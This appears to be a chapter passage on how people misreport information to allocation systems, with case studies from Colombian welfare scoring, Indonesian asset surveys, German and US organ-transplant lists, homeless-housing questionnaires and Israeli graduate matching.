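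Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the poverty scores of people interviewed between 1994 and 2003, about 18 million of them in the working version of the paper. Poverty varies gradually, so nearly as many people should score just above 47 as just below it. There was no clear break until 1997, but from 1998 the number of people fell abruptly at 47, and the drop grew over time. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal officials a presentation and a pamphlet that set out the scoring formula.

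Local politicians had used the system differently before then. Many people at first thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held far more interviews in the run-up to mayoral elections. This was strategic but not necessarily dishonest. Once officials knew the formula and residents knew they needed a low score, lowering scores became the better way to win votes.

The drop at 47 doesn't show who changed the reports. Residents could have lied, and there were stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and the results mostly matched the official scores, so in most places the culprits had falsified the answers rather than the scores. Camacho and Conover then searched for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and found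 about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% had scores below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. Residents lying separately could hardly explain the records of one municipality, which listed interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

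The drop was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before a vote. In their 2010 working paper, Camacho and Conover put the number of people with altered scores at roughly three million, or a third of the number who should have qualified, and the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it relies on household surveys to estimate what the honest scores would have been.

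Colombia's 1999 recession might have made more families poor, but it probably doesn't explain the drop at 47, because Camacho and Conover found no such drop when they applied the formula to surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain by lying. Municipalities also didn't shift their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods over time. Individual families may have lied, which could have lowered scores in general, but that doesn't explain why the drop appeared just after officials received the formula. It is less certain whether the manipulation did harm, since some families with altered scores may have been poor in ways that the formula missed.

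In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire, kept the formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Martha Bottia, Lina Cardona and Carlos Medina reported in 2008 that people were manipulating the new version too, despite the secret formula. The fourth version, in use since 2021, sorts households into groups from extreme poverty to not poor, and officials compare the answers with other government records.

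### One more question about televisions

Indonesia has never published the formula it uses to choose poor households for benefits, but people can see which possessions the interviewers ask about. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested what happens when the government adds a question. In 2015 it was about to interview 25 million households. In provinces chosen at random, interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and elsewhere they asked how many rooms the house had. They also asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or toilets, again chosen at random.

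Six months later, a separate national survey asked households everywhere about all four items. In the provinces where the earlier interviewers had asked about televisions, households were 15% less likely to report owning one. Because only about 11% of Indonesian households had a flat-screen television, the drop was fewer than two households in a hundred. Answers about rooms, SIM cards and toilets didn't change, and a year later the difference in televisions had disappeared.

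Banerjee and colleagues found no fall in television sales in the provinces with the television question, using figures from a market research firm whose retailers sold most of the country's large flat screens. They calculate that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from changes in reporting rather than buying. The number of active SIM cards didn't fall detectably either, although that estimate is less precise.

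This result differs from Colombia's but doesn't conflict with it, because Colombian officials knew the formula and the exact threshold, and could alter thousands of records at once. Indonesian households knew only that a television, one of 34 characteristics and possessions, might count against them. If they had fully understood the formula, each extra unit of spending would have cost them about 15% in expected benefits, giving them a strong reason to own less or hide more.

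The experiment also didn't directly measure lying to get benefits. The later survey had no effect on who received anything, so people who hid a television from it were probably being cautious with anyone from the government. Banerjee and colleagues couldn't measure how many households lied to the original interviewers, because in half of the provinces nobody asked about televisions. Retail sales also don't include old sets that a few households may have sold to neighbours. With four questions and only 34 provinces, one difference could arise by chance, though the television result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions tested.

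In 2025 Indonesia merged its lists of poor households into a single national database, which ranks households by estimated welfare. Interviewers and local officials still supply much of the information, so households still have a reason to hide assets such as a television.

### Doctors who report for their patients

A patient who needs a liver doesn't enter her own figures. Her doctors do, as the health worker does in MedEthEx, and they may care more about her than about strangers on the same waiting list. In Germany the order of the list depends largely on the MELD score, which estimates the risk of dying within three months from three blood values:

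MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Because dialysis lowers creatinine artificially, the scoring rule sets it at 4 mg/dl for any patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week, as *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* explains. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a healthy creatinine of 1 has a score of 15. If her doctor records two dialysis sessions that never took place, her score rises to 28 without any falsified blood tests.

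Doctors at Leipzig manipulated patient data. The hospital acknowledged that it had wrongly registered 38 people as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Transplant scandal prompts German reforms* (2013). The Sächsische Landesärztekammer, the medical association for Saxony, counted 72 faulty cases. The other 34 involved manipulated data about tumours or about alcoholic patients who hadn't abstained for long enough.

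The affair had begun in Göttingen in 2012, and auditors then examined every transplant programme in the country. They could compare what doctors had reported with the patients' files, which is much stronger evidence than a gap in a distribution. They examined 126 programmes for 2010 to 2012 and found clear breaches at four liver centres, according to the German doctors' journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2015). The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that they also found smaller breaches, with no sign of intent, at 15 of the 24 liver centres. The auditors may have missed some cases because they checked some files only by sampling, as the government told parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission*).

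Münster, one of the four centres, rejected the accusation, and a legal opinion, *Zum Prüfbericht LTx UKM Münster 2013*, argued that the auditors had misread the guideline on liver tumours by assuming it set a minimum tumour size. If the opinion is right, some of the reports there were accurate and the dispute was about what the rules required. The same argument can't justify reports of dialysis that didn't take place.

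A surgeon from Göttingen stood trial for attempted homicide. Prosecutors argued that patients further down the waiting list might have died because of his false reports. The court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's highest criminal court upheld the verdict in 2017. By then parliament had made it a crime to falsify a patient's data for the waiting list, with up to two years in prison. Hospitals also had to involve several doctors from different departments in each listing decision.

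The number of organ donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. The decline began before the scandal, so false reports can't have caused all of it, but they probably reduced the number of organs available to patients.

In 2018 the head of one of the auditing commissions described a real change of structure and culture in the transplant centres when presenting the Bundesärztekammer's *Jahresbericht 2017/2018 der Prüfungskommission und der Überwachungskommission* (2018). The commissions' *Tätigkeitsbericht 2020/2021 der Überwachungskommission und der Prüfungskommission* (2021) was also positive about the years 2016 to 2018. The commissions belong to the doctors' association, the hospitals and the health insurers, so they have some interest in reporting good news, but they had also published the bad news in 2013. They still operate, and their *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* covers the year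 to November 2025.

### Treatment that raises priority

An auditor can expose a dialysis session that never happened, but it is much harder to object to a treatment the patient really had. In October 2018 the American transplant network increased the number of priority levels for adults who need a heart transplant from three to six. A patient's level depends heavily on how doctors are supporting the heart. Someone with a balloon pump, which is threaded into the aorta to help the heart push blood, can qualify for the second-highest level, while someone on drugs alone usually ranks lower.

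William Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy*, compared about 1,600 patients who joined the heart transplant list in the months before the policy changed with a similar number who joined afterward. They assigned each earlier patient the level that patient would have had under the new rules. The share of patients in the second-highest level was about 14 percentage points higher in the later group. After the change, doctors used more balloon pumps and fewer drugs, and asked more often for exceptions to the criteria.

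None of this required a false entry. If a doctor puts in a balloon pump and records it, the record is true even if he would have chosen drugs under the old rules, and checking it against the patient's file will only confirm it. The pump is like the unread books in the school-admissions example, except that it can cause bleeding or infection and usually keeps the patient in hospital. Like a false dialysis entry, an unnecessary pump harms the people further down the list, but it may also harm the patient it is meant to help.

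Parker and colleagues' comparison can't show why a particular doctor chose a pump. Some patients may have been sicker than earlier patients, and doctors may have come to prefer temporary devices for medical reasons. An earlier reform offers a cleaner test. Until March 2002, American patients waiting for a liver moved up the list if they were in intensive care. Jason Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) showed that when that rule ended, intensive care use fell most in areas with several competing transplant centres. Differences in how sick the patients were would not easily explain that pattern.

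The six levels were still in force in 2025. In 2023 the network tightened the rules for balloon pumps and similar devices, so doctors generally have to show that drugs have failed or are unsuitable before a patient with such a device qualifies for the second-highest level. This makes the choice of treatment easier to check, but a doctor still has to judge when a drug has failed.

### People who understate their need

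In Colombia and at Leipzig, people exaggerated need. Homeless services in North America have had to deal with both exaggerated and understated need. From 2013, many communities there ranked homeless people for housing with the *VI-SPDAT* (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire from the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions. An interviewer asks about emergency hospital visits, drug use, mental illness, violence and risky behaviour such as exchanging sex for money. Most answers that indicate a problem add a point. A single adult can score up to 17, and a score of 8 or more suggests permanent housing with support.

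This is the closest of these systems to JEREMY, because people describe their own lives and the interviewer usually can't check what they say. Anyone who knows how the scoring works has a reason to answer yes, and some applicants and caseworkers do know. But answering yes also means telling a stranger something that is embarrassing or dangerous to reveal. A mother may fear that the authorities will take her children if she mentions drugs, and a man who has had bad experiences with hospitals may not want to discuss his mental health with anyone who works for the city. Homeless-service workers have described clients who denied a problem at the first interview and talked about it only months later, once they trusted the staff.

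These accounts are plausible, but they don't show how common the behaviour is. Some researchers have instead compared scores between racial groups. A 2019 analysis for the consultancy C4 Innovations, by Catriona Wilkey and colleagues, found that white people scored higher than people of colour in several American communities. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup found a similar gap between white and Black people in Los Angeles. The gap could arise because Black applicants distrust officials and disclose less. It could also come from the choice of questions, since a question about diagnosed illness favours people who have been able to see a doctor. Neither analysis had an independent measure of need, so neither can distinguish between these explanations. Molly Brown and colleagues also found in 2018 that the scores were not very reliable and didn't predict who would return to homeless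 services.

People who hide a problem out of shame aren't trying to change the decision, so they aren't misreporting by the definition used here, although their answers are just as false. Fines and audits don't help them. If the designer discounts everyone's reported hardship to allow for exaggeration, the hardship of people who already understated theirs is underestimated even more. Asking again later, through someone the person trusts, might help more than a better payment rule.

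OrgCode announced around the start of 2021 that it would phase out the questionnaire. No single replacement has taken over. Some communities have written their own questions or let caseworkers decide together, and others have kept a version of the original. In 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, switched to a statistical model that uses county records to predict whether someone will end up in jail, in a psychiatric hospital or repeatedly in an emergency room. People don't have to disclose anything painful and can't easily exaggerate their need. But the records show contact with institutions, which is only a rough guide to need. Newcomers have few records, so the county needs an alternative procedure for them. Someone the police often stop may also seem more at risk than someone equally ill whom they ignore.

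### False rankings that gain nothing

If people lie only to gain, a strategyproof mechanism should stop them from lying. In 2014 Israeli universities began using one, a version of *deferred acceptance*, to fill their graduate places in psychology. Each applicant submits a ranking. The computer sends her application to her first choice, which provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Anyone rejected goes to the next choice on her list, where she competes on equal terms with people who put it first. This continues until every applicant either holds a place or has reached the end of her list. Trying for a place she is unlikely to get therefore doesn't reduce an applicant's chances at her other choices.

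Some programmes offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships were prestigious, carried no obligations and were worth about $2,000 to $23,000 a year for a master's degree. The departments never saw the rankings. An applicant who ranked the unfunded place above the funded one, or listed only the unfunded one, therefore almost certainly misreported her preferences. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) used this to detect false rankings without knowing applicants' other preferences.

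In an earlier version of the paper, Hassidim and colleagues report that 137 of the 704 relevant rankings from 2014 and 2015 (19.5%) were false in this way. The applicants were educated people making one of the most important decisions of their careers, and every email from the system had included an instruction to rank honestly. The count does not include other false rankings, such as those that put a second choice first.

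Hassidim and colleagues considered whether these applicants might have had sensible reasons. An applicant who wanted a short list would leave out a scholarship but never rank it below the same programme without one. An applicant who disliked scholarships for some private reason should have ranked them low at every programme. Stricter counts allow for both possibilities.

| Rankings that count as false | Share |
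|---|---|
| Scholarship left out or ranked too low | 19.5% of 704 |
| Scholarship ranked below the same place without it | 11.2% of 652 |
| Scholarship ranked higher at one programme but not at another | 8.3% of 289 |
| The order itself reversed at one programme but not at another | 4.9% of 265 |

Careless clicking probably explains few of the false rankings, since fewer than 4% of the applicants who submitted them mentioned any technical problem in a later telephone survey. Many said they had little chance of a scholarship or had hoped to improve their chances of admission. As in the laboratory, confusion about the rules seems the most likely explanation. Fear of disappointment could also play a part. Someone who expects to be refused a scholarship may prefer not to ask, and then her ranking reflects something she cares about. If she leaves it out only because she thinks asking is pointless,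 she isn't trying to change the decision.

Few applicants lost a scholarship as a direct result of misreporting. Hassidim and colleagues reran the match with corrected rankings for the 130 applicants whose latest ranking was false. When they moved each place with a scholarship to just above the same place without one, three more people would have received a scholarship. When they moved it to the top of the list, ten would have. Each had lost at least about $2,000 a year. Most of the others wouldn't have won a scholarship anyway, partly because the mistake was most common among weaker applicants. Applicants whom no department wanted were about twice as likely to misreport.

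Weak applicants may misreport because they find the rules harder to understand or because they expect to lose. To separate these explanations, Hassidim and colleagues returned to Li's prize experiment, where priority was random. Someone with the lowest priority score was about 37 percentage points more likely to submit a false ranking than the same person with the highest score, so expecting to lose was enough to make people misreport, whatever their ability. An ethical system that helps the worst-off would have many users who expect to lose.

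Telling people that honesty is safe may not be enough if they don't believe it. Parents in Denver and New Orleans were told this about their cities' school-choice systems, but researchers from the Center on Reinventing Public Education found that few trusted it. Alex Rees-Jones surveyed 579 medical students about the American match for junior doctors, and 17% admitted submitting a ranking that differed from their true preferences, though only 5% gave strategic reasons. Surveys probably miss some cases, because in Israel only 29 of the 53 respondents who had submitted an obviously false ranking admitted it.

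The Israeli match still appears to use the same basic rule. Hassidim and colleagues recommend that designers give applicants more help with the decision. They cite a proposal by the Denver and New Orleans researchers for practice lotteries, in which parents could try different rankings and see the results.
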